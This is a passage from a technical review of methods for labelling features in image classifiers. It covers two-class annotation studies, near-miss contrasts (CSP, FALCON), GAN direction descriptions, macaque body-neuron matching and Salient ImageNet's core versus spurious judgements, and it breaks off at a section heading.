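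The paper's two other human studies have better baselines. Both used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because synthetic images of such a model's features are easier to interpret. The model's sparse layer used about 39 features per class.

In one experiment, Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. Annotators saw synthetic images of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The model ranked all three photographs in the top 10 per cent of test images for likelihood of belonging to the class, and one in the top 0.01 per cent. Annotators chose the top-ranked photograph 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the standard layer, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. With the sparse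 layer, they did better than chance even when the top-ranked photograph belonged to a different class (57.3 per cent).

The other study concerned the model's mistakes. For a photograph x with true class l and predicted class p, Wong and colleagues scored each feature i by how much it favoured the wrong answer:

γᵢ = (W[p, i] − W[l, i]) · fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation and W[p, i] is its weight for class p. In 5,673 cases, setting the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected the mistake. Annotators saw 1,330 of these photographs, each with two synthetic images. One showed the feature that most favoured the true class. The other showed either the feature behind the mistake or one drawn at random from all 2,048. They matched the feature behind the mistake to the photograph far more often than the random one (the 71 and 17 per cent given earlier), and judged it a better match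 than the true class's feature in 60.1 per cent of cases, against 10.6 per cent for the random feature.

A random feature is easy to reject, because most of the 2,048 features are unrelated to any given photograph. But the control does show that annotators weren't accepting whatever they saw. A similar control in the two-class task would have needed only another batch of photographs.

Wong and colleagues also didn't compare labels based on images from one class with labels for the same features based on images from two. The 19-point gap is between two decision layers, and annotators saw images from two classes for both. A direct test would give one group six photographs from one class and another group three from each of two classes, then check which group's labels better predicted the feature's activation on new images.

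Without such a test, only reasoning supports showing a second class. The reasoning is good, but how much a second class helps depends heavily on which class it is.

### How much a second class should help

A toy model, which uses no data from the study, illustrates this dependence. Suppose a feature responds to one pattern, and photographs of the first class also contain n other patterns that do not affect it. Each of these n patterns also appears in photographs of the second class with probability p, independently of the others. The annotator rules out every pattern missing from the second class and picks one of the rest at random.

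If k false patterns survive, the annotator is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over all the possible values of k gives

P(right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (k + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k patterns survive. Since C(n, k)/(k + 1) equals C(n + 1, k + 1)/(n + 1), the sum simplifies to

P(right) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1)p).

With one class, no false pattern is ruled out, so the chance of a correct label is 1/(n + 1). With three classes, a false pattern remains possible only if it appears in both added classes, so p² replaces p, and with four classes p³ does. The table gives the chance of a correct label when there are four false patterns.

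| Classes shown | p = 0.1 (distant) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 (similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Adding a distant second class raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.82, while adding a very similar one barely changes it. One distant class does slightly better than three added classes at p = 0.5, which reach 0.78. A researcher limited to six photographs should therefore take care to choose a second class that is very different from the first. If the first class is ballplayers behind a fence, bears in a zoo would be a much better second class than softball players.

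It is unrealistic to assume that false patterns appear independently, since images of a baseball field usually also show the uniform, the dirt and the bat. At the other extreme, all four false patterns would appear together with probability p or not at all, and the chance of a correct label would be (1 − p) + p/5. At p = 0.5 that is 0.60, well above the 0.39 in the table. This is an average of two cases. The annotator is certain to be right if the second class has a different setting but has a one-in-five chance if the setting is the same, so the choice of second class matters even more than it does when the patterns are independent.

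People also don't pick patterns at random. They probably prefer ones that are large and easy to name. If a conspicuous false pattern remains alongside a faint true one, the chance of a correct label will be lower than the formula gives.

Adding more classes doesn't rule out some false patterns, because they appear alongside the true pattern in every class. For example, chain-link fences usually have metal posts, whether they stand behind a baseball player or a bear. If one such false pattern remains, an annotator who guesses at random among the remaining patterns has at most a 0.50 chance of choosing the true one. To tell whether the feature responds to the fence or its posts, the researcher needs an image that has one without the other.

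### Where the design breaks down

Wong and colleagues drew their pairs at random from the classes that shared a feature. The two classes in a pair may still be similar, because similar classes share more features. They found that the more features two classes shared in the sparse layer, the more often the model confused them. In one robust model, "pier" and "suspension bridge" shared at least five features, and the model confused them in 16 per cent of cases in one direction and 24 per cent in the other. Photographs of both are likely to show water, sky, railings and a long straight deck. If one of the shared features responds to railings, showing images of the second class does almost nothing to rule out the deck as what it responds to.

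There should be plenty of better pairs to choose from. If each class used 25 of the 2,048 features at random, about a quarter of the half-million possible pairs of classes would share at least one. Real models do not assign features at random, but a researcher could probably often pick the least similar pair of classes that share a given feature. One easy way to judge similarity would be to measure how often the model confuses the two classes.

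Polysemantic units cause a different problem, because the design assumes that the same pattern activates the feature in both classes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators called one filter "wheel" for cars and "leg" for cows. This filter would break the assumption, unless wheels and legs share some deeper pattern. A careful annotator who saw three cars and three cows might answer that there is no common pattern. The feature would then seem uninterpretable, even though annotators had easily named it within each class.

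A less careful annotator might name something that the cars and cows happen to share, such as a road. The toy model gives an idea of how often this could happen. If the feature has a different trigger in each class and the first class has four false patterns, the probability that at least one of them also appears in the second class is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. That is 34 per cent at p = 0.1 and 94 per cent at p = 0.5. Distant pairs reduce this risk too, because they have less in common that an annotator could mistake for the trigger.

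The design does have one advantage with these units, because choosing images class by class can reveal patterns that a unit's strongest images miss, as with the wheel filter. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine strongest images may show only one of several kinds of pattern that a unit prefers. If annotators also labelled each class separately, a researcher could see whether a "no" for the pair came from two clear but different patterns or from no recognisable pattern.

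The class names may also influence the answers. Someone who reads "ballplayer" above three photographs is likely to think of baseball before looking closely. Wong and colleagues explain in *Debuggable Deep Networks* that annotators in their prediction study who knew the class was "car" might choose the photograph closest to their own idea of a car, regardless of how the model detects cars. The two-class task needs the names for its questions about objects and surroundings, but annotators could describe the pattern before seeing them.

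Annotators also had to search whole photographs, since the task included no activation masks. Masks would work well with images from a second class, which can separate patterns that fall under the same highlight. Wong and colleagues could have made the masks with LIME, which they used elsewhere in the paper to find the regions that activated a deep feature. LIME divides an image into small regions and estimates how much each one contributes to an output.

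This design can't be used for a feature that matters to only one class, because there is no second class to show images from. Such features are probably uncommon in ImageNet, because if each of the 1,000 classes uses about 25 of the 2,048 features, a feature would matter to 12 classes on average. But in a model with ten classes that each used 25 of those features at random, about nine in ten of the features in use would matter to a single class. The design is therefore hard to apply to classifiers with few classes, such as one that sorts medical scans into a few diagnoses.

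One way around this is to drop the requirement that the model use the feature for both classes. Any photograph that strongly activates the feature can then serve as the contrast, regardless of its class or the feature's weight for that class. An annotator would learn just as much from a photograph of a bear behind a fence if the model didn't use fences to recognise bears.

### Pasting in a fence

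Wong and colleagues tested some of the patterns that annotators had identified as part of the surroundings, including the ballplayer's fence, by editing them into other photographs. They chose a pattern and the class it was supposed to suggest, then picked photographs from other classes and marked by hand where the pattern should go in each. They found pictures of the pattern with an automated web search and blended one into the marked region.

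In *Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong and colleagues added a fence to the background of photographs of people playing basketball and tennis, which the sparse model had correctly labelled "basketball" and "racket". The fence changed the model's answer to "ballplayer", and adding water to other photographs changed it to "snorkel". They report that such edits worked consistently with the sparse layer and in some cases with the standard layer. They show representative examples but give no success rate.

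However, the basketball and tennis photographs already showed people playing sport, so the fence may have changed the model's answer from one sport to another without being enough to suggest a ballplayer by itself. Each edit also covered part of the original background, such as the court, which may have been evidence for the correct answer. Pasting a brick wall into the same region would have shown how much of the change came from the fence and how much from hiding the background.

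The edits also tested only patterns that annotators had identified and judged to be part of the surroundings. They can confirm that "chain-link fence" was a good answer, but they don't show how many of the other descriptions were right. To find that out, the researchers would have had to test a random sample of the labels, including some they expected to fail.

Pasted images can also look unnatural, and a model may react to the blended edges. Neuhaus (2023) avoided this in *Spurious Features Everywhere* by searching for real photographs that contained the suspected pattern but not the class's object. These photographs form Spurious ImageNet, a dataset for measuring how much a classifier depends on such patterns. Spurious features found in a robust model also misled ordinary classifiers. Real photographs allow somewhat less control, because an unedited photograph of a fence has no otherwise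 identical version without the fence. But they show that the mistake can happen with images a model might encounter in practice.

### Related methods since 2021

Some recent systems look for a common pattern without contrasting classes. In *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025), a model that reads both images and text received a set of captioned images that strongly activated a unit. It was prompted to name exactly one visual pattern that all the images shared, such as "Strawberry-based dessert or dish".

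If the strongest images come from varied settings, the model gets some of the benefit of a second class by luck. If they all show strawberry desserts on white plates, nothing in the instructions helps the model separate the strawberries from the plates. The prompt also opens with the question of whether a common pattern exists, but the required answer format doesn't allow "none". Wong and colleagues' annotators had that option and often used it. The captions raise the same concern as class names, because a caption that mentions strawberries may suggest the answer before the model has compared the images.

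A more closely related method comes from neuroscience. Some brain regions contain neurons that respond mainly to one category, such as bodies, but occasionally respond strongly to an unrelated object. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and Ghamkhari Nejad (2024) looked for the features that such objects share with bodies. They modelled each neuron's responses using the activations of an artificial neural network. For an object that excited the neuron, they found the most similar image in a set of body images, comparing only the features that affected that neuron's response. Finally, they traced the shared activations back to the pixels of both images and suppressed the rest, which highlighted the regions the two had in common.

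Unlike the Mechanical Turk task, this method matches individual images, so the object doesn't need to belong to a class that the neuron prefers, and it marks where the shared pattern is. The search picks the body image most similar in what drives the neuron, but that image may be similar in other ways too. A person naming the pattern would do better with a pair of images that share the highlighted feature and as little else as possible. The highlights show what drives the artificial network's model of the neuron, so they also depend on how well the network predicts the real neuron.

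## Contrasting with similar images that leave the unit quiet, and with edited pairs

A bear behind a zoo fence and a ballplayer are different scenes that both activate the unit. Mill's method of difference instead compares similar scenes that produce different responses, such as a ballplayer with a fence and one without. Researchers have found such pairs by searching photo collections, and have created them by generating the second image from the first.

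### Finding the near-miss

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* has a simple rule for the search. Start with one of the unit's top-activating images, x⁺. Ignore every image in the collection that activates the unit at or above its average, μ, and pick the most similar of the rest:

x⁻ = the image x with f(x) < μ that maximises ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x)⟩.

Here f(x) is the unit's activation and φ(x) is the image's embedding, a list of numbers from the vision-language model CLIP, which produces similar lists for images with similar content. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. All the embeddings have length 1, so the dot product is 1 for identical embeddings and lower for less similar ones. In their main experiments, the researchers found a near-miss for each of the 30 images that activated a unit most strongly.

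A cut-off at the average works well for a unit that seldom responds. If an SAE unit has an activation of 5 for one image in a hundred and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.05, so every near-miss has an activation below 0.05. The cut-off works less well for a unit that is always somewhat active. If the activations range from 0.4 to 1.0 with an average of 0.7, an image with an activation of 0.69 counts as quiet, though it may contain a faint version of the pattern.

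The other difficulty is that two photographs rarely differ in only one way. Say the most similar photograph of a ballplayer that leaves the unit quiet lacks both the fence and the dirt, because the photographer was facing the grass. Of the 26 possible labels in the ballplayer example, 13 fit that result, compared with eight when someone paints out only the fence. A second near-miss that lacks the fence and the bat but includes the dirt would reduce the 13 to 10. But if every near-miss lacks both the fence and the dirt, adding more leaves the number at 13.

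### Better suggestions from a labelling model

The researchers first used near-misses to get better suggestions for labels. They showed vision-language models from the InternVL family a grid of nine top-activating images and asked for three concepts that all nine shared, in at most four words each. In a second version, they added a grid of the nine near-misses and asked for concepts present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second.

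For 200 units from an SAE, each version produced 600 labels. About 390 were distinct without the near-misses, compared with 529 with them. One unit's strongest images showed women in various settings, and its near-misses mostly showed men. The labels suggested for this unit included human activities when the near-misses were left out, but were consistently about women when they were included.

More specific labels aren't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers also checked them against other photographs. They used a second vision-language model, SigLIP, to estimate how well each photograph fitted a label, then correlated those estimates with the unit's activations. Including the near-misses significantly improved the correlation for all but one of the InternVL models. The largest gain, over 18 per cent, was for a model with 38 billion parameters.

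### Subtracting the cat

Near-misses can also help choose a label from a list. SemanticLens averages the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a unit most strongly, then picks the label whose text embedding is most similar to that average. The two can be compared because CLIP places images and text in the same space. If a unit responds to cartons but its strongest images show cats sitting in cartons, the average may be closer to "cat" than to "carton".

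Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) corrects for this by removing from each strong image some of what it shares with its near-miss:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much is subtracted. CSP then adds up the vectors v for all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label most similar to the total.

As a simple example, suppose that "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, each with length 1. The strong image is 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, and the near-miss is pure cat. Their dot product is 0.8, so

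v = 0.6 carton + 0.8(1 − γ) cat.

At γ = 0, which means no subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6, so the label is "cat". The label changes to "carton" at γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5, "carton" still scores 0.6 and "cat" scores 0.4, and at γ = 1 the score for "cat" is 0.

CSP subtracts only as much of the near-miss as the strong image contains. Subtracting the whole near-miss would be simpler, but it would leave 0.6 carton − 0.2 cat, which favours labels for being unlike cats.

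Subtraction works cleanly in this example because the near-miss has nothing in common with a carton, but in practice it can remove part of the right answer. For one SAE unit that responded to elephants, the near-misses showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed so much of the animal content that CSP labeled the unit "elephant tree", a plant. At γ = 0.5, it labeled the unit "African elephant".

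The method can also fail when a unit responds only to two patterns together, such as a cat in a carton. A cat without a carton is a valid near-miss, but subtracting it leaves "carton", and an empty carton wouldn't excite the unit. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The ballplayer example has the same limit, because painting out the fence can't show whether the unit responds to the fence alone or only to the fence and uniform together.

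### How much the near-misses add

To test the chosen labels, the researchers followed an approach that Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced in *CoSy* (2024). They gave each label to an image generator, fed the resulting pictures to the vision model and measured the unit's average activation. They divided this by the unit's highest activation on any photograph in the probing dataset, so a score of 100 per cent means the generated pictures activated the unit as strongly, on average, as its best photograph did.

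The researchers tested 200 units in each of four models (two ResNets and two SAEs). The table shows the average scores across the four. For the first column of scores, the candidate labels came only from a long list of ImageNet class names. For the second, they added labels InternVL generated from strong images alone, and for the third, they instead added labels it generated from strong images and near-misses. The Linear Explanations method fits a unit's whole range of activations.

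| Method for choosing the label | Class names only | With labels from strong images | With labels from strong images and near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 39.5% | 42.8% | 44.1% |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 40.9% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

Using near-misses to choose the label clearly helped. With class names only, full-strength CSP scored about five points higher than SemanticLens. CSP also weights images by activation, which SemanticLens doesn't, but this probably explains little of the gap in ResNet-50, because raising γ from 0.1 to 1 while keeping the weighting increased the score from 28.6 to 34.4 per cent. Simply subtracting the near-misses' average embedding gave 28.4 per cent, hardly better than SemanticLens at 28.2 per cent.

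Using near-misses to suggest labels helped much less, raising full-strength CSP by 1.1 points over labels based on strong images alone. This gain was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from ResNet-50 and one SAE, and the other two models gained 0.3 points or less. Some of the gain may also have come from having more labels to choose from, since the prompts with near-misses produced fewer duplicates.

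Linear Explanations did better than CSP when the researchers correlated activations with SigLIP's estimates across ordinary photographs, at about 0.28 against 0.24 with class names only. CSP is good at finding a pattern that excites a unit strongly, but it may describe the unit's weaker responses less well.

Two examples show why near-misses can help. One SAE unit's strongest images nearly all showed a spider on a web. Other methods labelled the unit "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures matching those labels barely activated it. The near-misses contained spiders and insects without webs, and CSP's label was "spider web", which activated the unit strongly. The unit's fifth-strongest image, a web with no spider, supports that label. For another unit, CSP's label changed from "animals in snow" to "snow-covered ground" when InternVL was given the near-misses, and the score rose from 73 to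 93 per cent.

### Skin lesions

Near-misses help most when the strong images look alike to a non-specialist, but subtraction is also riskiest in those cases. The researchers applied CSP to 64 SAE units in a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and GPT-5.2 suggested the labels. They had no suitable image generator, so they scored the labels only by correlation, using a vision-language model for dermatology.

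With full-strength subtraction and only the eight diagnoses as possible labels, CSP's average correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. The strong images and near-misses were too similar, with an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair that similar, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original, since √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. Much of what is left may be an accidental difference between two photographs. Half-strength subtraction leaves a vector about 0.56 times as long as the original.

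CSP had the highest correlation in the experiment, 0.25, at half strength and with suggestions based on near-misses. CLIP-Dissect had 0.23, and each figure had a standard error of about 0.02, so this is weak evidence that CSP is better.

One unit is still good evidence for the method. Several other methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The near-misses were close-ups of the same kind, so that label couldn't explain the difference in activation. CSP labelled the unit "longitudinal nail streaks". A dermatologist would have to judge whether this label is right and useful, and the researchers call for such evaluation.

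### FALCON deletes words that also fit quiet images

CSP builds on FALCON, a labelling system that Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) described in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. FALCON takes the images that activate a unit most strongly, crops them to the regions that excited it, and uses CLIP to search 400 million captions for the five that best match each crop. To score each word in those captions, it takes each crop's similarity to its best-matching caption that contains the word, or zero if none does, and averages these values over all the crops.

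The images that activated one unit most strongly showed komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops. The word "white" scored highest, at 0.37, followed by "dog" at 0.30. The more specific words "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" scored between 0.16 and 0.29. FALCON then repeated the process for similar images that left the unit quiet. The words for those images included "dog" and "white", so FALCON deleted both and kept the other four.

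FALCON uses activations from the model under study, rather than CLIP, to find the quiet images. The unit's own activation must be below its average, and the activations of all the other units in the layer must be close to their average pattern for the strong images (a dot product of at least 0.7). This is a sensible way to apply the method of difference, because it makes the two sets similar by the model's own measure. But it may cause problems when several units respond to the same pattern. If a model has five units that respond to fences, an image that matches on the other four probably contains a fence, and FALCON could then delete "fence" from the fifth unit's label.

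Deletion can also remove words that matter. If a photograph of a white dog leaves the unit quiet, being a white dog isn't enough to excite it. Whiteness may still matter, because the unit might respond only to coats that are both white and shaggy. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* similarly criticises FALCON for removing words that may be partly relevant, and uses a graded subtraction instead.

FALCON's other limitation is that it can label few units. Kalibhat and colleagues considered only units that responded strongly to more than ten images. These made up between 6 and 26 per cent of the final layer in six models trained without class labels, and under 1 per cent in a ResNet-50 trained with them. The researchers covered more of each model by labelling groups of units that were active together. In one model, a unit responded to both mushrooms and underwater corals. It was active with a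 second unit for morel mushrooms and with a third for coral patterns.

### What people did with the quiet images

Unusually, Kalibhat and colleagues also showed quiet images to people. Mechanical Turk workers saw a unit's strongest crops as Group A, its quiet images as Group B, and the six words that FALCON ranked highest. They judged which words were related to Group A but not to Group B. Three workers judged each of 600 words, and 84 per cent of the words counted as related.

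The scoring was generous, however. According to the paper's main text, workers chose the related words, but according to a table caption, they chose the unrelated ones. The caption fits the scoring rule, which counted a word as unrelated only if at least 65 per cent of workers (two out of three) had chosen it. Workers who selected very few words would therefore have made FALCON look better. The study also didn't include deliberately wrong words to test how often workers would reject them.

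In another experiment, workers saw both groups for 115 units and picked the best of three descriptions. They chose FALCON's 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent for MILAN's and 0.1 per cent for Network Dissection's. But they had been told to pick a description of Group A that did not fit Group B, and only FALCON had used Group B to produce its description. Neither experiment included a version of FALCON without the deletion step, so they don't measure how much the quiet images contributed.

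Kopf and colleagues got a very different result when they tested FALCON's labels with generated pictures. They measured how often a picture generated from the label activated the unit more than an ordinary photograph did. The correct labels are known for units in the output layer of a ResNet-18. For these units, the correct label scored 98 per cent, a random label scored 47 per cent, and FALCON's labels scored about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

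Both findings can be right. Workers judged whether words fitted the images they were shown, while Kopf and colleagues tested whether the words predicted the unit's response to new images. They also picked 50 units at random from each layer, most of which may not have met FALCON's requirements. Their main comparison seems to have used an adapted version of FALCON, so it is a harsh test of the original system.

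Most of the evidence for using near-misses comes from automatic labellers scored by other models. Kalibhat and colleagues had people judge finished labels rather than write their own, and the CSP study had no human evaluation. Some experiments show people a unit's strongest and weakest images together, but the weakest images may not resemble the strongest, and participants have to recognise the pattern rather than name it.

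People would probably benefit from near-misses too, since a missing fence is easier to notice when the two photographs are side by side. But they might focus on an obvious difference unrelated to the unit, such as the colour of a uniform. Showing several pairs at once would make that less likely.

### Before and after a step

An image generator can produce pairs that match much more closely than any two photographs. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers z into a picture, G(z). Adding a fixed list of numbers d, called a direction, to z changes the picture but often preserves most of the scene. The researchers wanted to know what each direction does.

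A randomly chosen direction tends to change many things at once, so Schwettmann and colleagues searched for directions that altered the activations in one of the generator's layers as little as possible. They also made the directions for different layers perpendicular to one another, to cover different kinds of change. They found 20 directions for each of 64 starting lists and applied all 1,280 to four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets), which gave 5,120 pairs of images.

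For each description, a Mechanical Turk worker saw one pair, the original picture on the left and the picture after the step on the right, and wrote one or two sentences about how the scene had changed. The 5,120 descriptions cost $0.06 each, about $307 in total. One worker wrote that snow had been added to a cottage scene, the sky was electric blue with eerie dark clouds, and it looked colder.

This task avoids the problem of patterns that merely co-occur in top-activating images. When a step along a direction adds snow and darkens the sky, the step caused both changes. Anything that stayed the same is ruled out, and any accurate description of the difference correctly describes what the step did to that picture.

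But the description may cover several changes, and it applies to only one starting picture. To separate the changes, Schwettmann and colleagues reduced each description to a list of words. The cottage became "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold". They then assumed that a direction is roughly the sum of a smaller direction for each word, and found the word directions E that minimise

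‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖².

Each row of D is a direction that a worker described, and the matching row of W has a 1 for every word in the description and a 0 for every other word. The first term measures how badly the sums reproduce the original directions. The second keeps the word directions short, with λ set to 100.

The calculation can separate "snow" from "dark" if some descriptions contain one word without the other. If "snow" and "cold" always appeared together, their columns in W would be identical and the two words would get the same direction. Words that co-occur in the descriptions would then cause the same problem as patterns that co-occur in the photographs.

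To test the results, Schwettmann and colleagues showed new workers a fresh picture and four altered versions of it, and asked which version showed a given word. Workers chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Colours and lighting were easiest. In kitchens, every worker recognised "blue", but only 13 per cent of answers for "wall" were correct. The earlier workers may have used "wall" mostly to say where something had changed, in which case it wouldn't correspond to any single change.

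Accuracy fell to 39 per cent when the researchers applied a direction learned from one kind of scene to another. Some words make little sense in a new setting, as "kitchen appliances" would if added to a lake. Even so, the drop shows that a label based on edited pairs may hold only for scenes like those in the pairs.

These directions are also inputs that change the picture, whereas a classifier unit's activation is an output that depends on the picture. To label a classifier's unit with edited pairs, a researcher would have to edit a picture until the unit went quiet and then ask people what had changed. If the edit both removed a fence and dimmed the light, the researcher would need another pair to find out which change had quieted the unit.

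### Objects that excite body neurons

Lappe and colleagues recorded from body neurons in two regions of the macaque brain. They paired an object that excited these neurons with a picture of a body and highlighted what the two shared. Like the two-class design, this kept the response while changing the scene.

The researchers showed the monkeys 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in various poses and recorded the responses at sites that each picked up several nearby neurons. For each site, they trained a simple model to predict the response from a weighted sum of features in a ResNet-50. They then used these models to choose objects from a set of 6,857 and recorded the responses to those objects. Although the models were trained only on pictures of the macaque, their predictions for objects correlated significantly with the real responses at about 94 per cent of sites in one region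 and 95 per cent in the other. This suggests that the same visual features drive the responses to bodies and to objects.

To decide which features an object and a body share, Lappe and colleagues calculated a number for each feature i:

βᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ)(bᵢwᵢ) / (‖a⊙w‖ ‖b⊙w‖),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the feature's activations for the object and the body, and wᵢ is its weight in the model of the site. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the double bars give the length of a list. The sum of all the βᵢ measures how similar the two images are in the features that matter to the site.

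Here is a made-up case with three features:

| Feature | Object | Body | Weight | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and thin | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Round | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Roundness drives the response to the object, but the body isn't round, so β is zero. Both images are grey, but greyness doesn't affect the site, so it gets zero too. "Long and thin" is the only property that both images share and that affects the site.

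The method then maps which pixels in each image affect each feature and combines the maps using the βᵢ as weights. Because each map has the same overall strength, the combined highlight can't be stronger than the similarity between the images. If the images share little that matters, the highlight is faint. This happened with some objects that strongly excited a site but had no close match among the bodies. The site may have preferred something that none of the macaque pictures showed, or the model may have missed part of what drives the site.

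The highlights often linked part of an object to part of a body, such as an extended structure to an arm or shoulder. Different sites sometimes had different highlights on the same object. In one case, the highlighted part matched a leg for one site and a torso for another. A person looking at whole images could easily miss this.

Lappe and colleagues selected these examples from sites where the model predicted responses to objects well. They propose testing the highlights by showing the monkey only the highlighted fragments. If a fragment excited the neurons as much as the whole object did, this would be good evidence that it contained the pattern.

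### What each contrast can rule out

| Contrast | Can rule out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong image and near-miss | Patterns in both images, as sufficient causes of the response | Which of the remaining differences matters, and whether a shared pattern is also needed |
| Generated image before and after a step | Anything the step did not change | Which of several changes deserves the label, and whether the step has the same effect on other scenes |
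| Two strong images from different categories | Patterns in only one of the images, if both excite the unit for the same reason | Patterns that appear in both, and separate causes in each image |

Near-misses and images from other categories rule out different labels, so combining them narrows the choice even when each example is imperfect. In the ballplayer example, the near-miss that lacked both the fence and the dirt left 13 of the 26 labels possible. Adding the bear behind a zoo fence, which excites the unit without any dirt, uniform or bat, leaves only "fence" and "fence or dirt". Testing the unit on a photograph of bare dirt would then show which of the two is right.

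## Deciding whether the pattern belongs to the object or its surroundings

A labelling task can ask whether a pattern is part of the object without asking annotators to name it. This is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model recognises ballplayers by their surroundings, because "fence" and "fence or dirt" are different labels but both describe the surroundings. Annotators in the two-class study answered this question after describing the pattern. Singla and Feizi (2021) made it the main question in *Salient ImageNet*.

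They call a pattern core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. In an early trial, they told Mechanical Turk workers that a pattern was spurious if removing it would leave the object's label unchanged. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. The final instructions asked only whether the pattern was part of the object.

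### Choosing five features for each class

Singla and Feizi used the deep features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. For each class i, they took the training images that the model assigned to that class and averaged the activation of each feature j. They then multiplied this average, r̄ⱼ(i), by the weight that the last layer gives the feature for the class:

importance(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) · W[i, j].

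Multiplying a feature's average activation by its weight gives its average contribution to the class's score. A feature with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, so it ranks above one with an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of 1, which contributes 0.2. An earlier method looked for features that predicted the model's mistakes, but it misses features that lead the model to the right answer for the wrong reason.

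Workers judged the five highest-ranked features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 class-feature pairs in all. Singla and Feizi picked the classes on which two models were most and least accurate, so the classes were not a random sample.

### Two panels and a question

One panel illustrated the feature with the five images that activated it most, out of those the model assigned to the class, and heatmaps that were red where the feature responded. It also included copies of these images in which Singla and Feizi had adjusted the pixels over 25 steps to raise the feature's activation, which exaggerates the pattern it detects. The second panel described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three ordinary photographs.

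Workers said whether the red region fell on the main object, a separate object or the background. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason. Five workers judged each pair, for $0.10 apiece. A pair counted as spurious if most of them chose "separate object" or "background".

The altered copies help when the red region covers two things. For one feature, it covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy strengthened the wires. But in their written reasons, workers used "highlighted", the task's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its term for the altered copies, only 29 times. Some of this gap is expected, because the instructions allowed workers to ignore the copies when the red region covered a single object, but they probably still based most of their judgements on the heatmaps.

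People can agree on whether a feature responds to the object or its surroundings without agreeing on what to call the pattern. For one feature of the class "ruffed grouse", all five workers chose "main object", though they variously described the focus as the feathers, the wing and the bird. With only free-text answers, researchers would have had to decide which of the three descriptions was right.

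Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, about 14 per cent, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so a longer list would probably have included more of them.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the task to the other 768 classes. Workers judged 468 of the 3,840 new pairs spurious, about 12 per cent. They report a combined total of 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes, although the separate counts add up to 628. Only 137 workers supplied the 19,200 new answers, an average of 140 each, so one person's habits could have affected many labels.

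### Checking the heatmaps further down the ranking

Five images are too few to train or test a model on. Singla and Feizi wanted to apply each judgement to many more images, using the heatmap to mark the core or spurious region in each. This works only if the heatmap still marks the same pattern in images that activate the feature less strongly.

For each of the 160 spurious pairs, the researchers took the 65 training images of the class with the highest activations, about 5 per cent of the class. They showed workers the top five and bottom five of these 65, with heatmaps, and asked whether both sets focused on the same pattern, collecting five new answers per pair. For 152 of the 160 pairs (95 per cent), most workers answered "same".

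The extension went further down the ranking, to the top 260 images (20 per cent of the class), and also covered core pairs. Workers saw the five of these images with the lowest activations and ten drawn at random from the rest, in three panels ordered by activation. They marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then compared the panels. The check succeeded for 96.5 per cent of core pairs (4,216 of 4,370) but only 86.8 per cent of spurious pairs (547 of 630).

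It is unclear how strict this check was. Singla and colleagues give the pass mark as a majority of the five workers, but *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives it as at least four of five, while reporting the same total of 4,763 successes. Either way, the check tests only whether the highlight is consistent, so workers should answer "same" if it covers both a fence and the player behind it in all 15 photographs.

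### Why spurious patterns hold up less well

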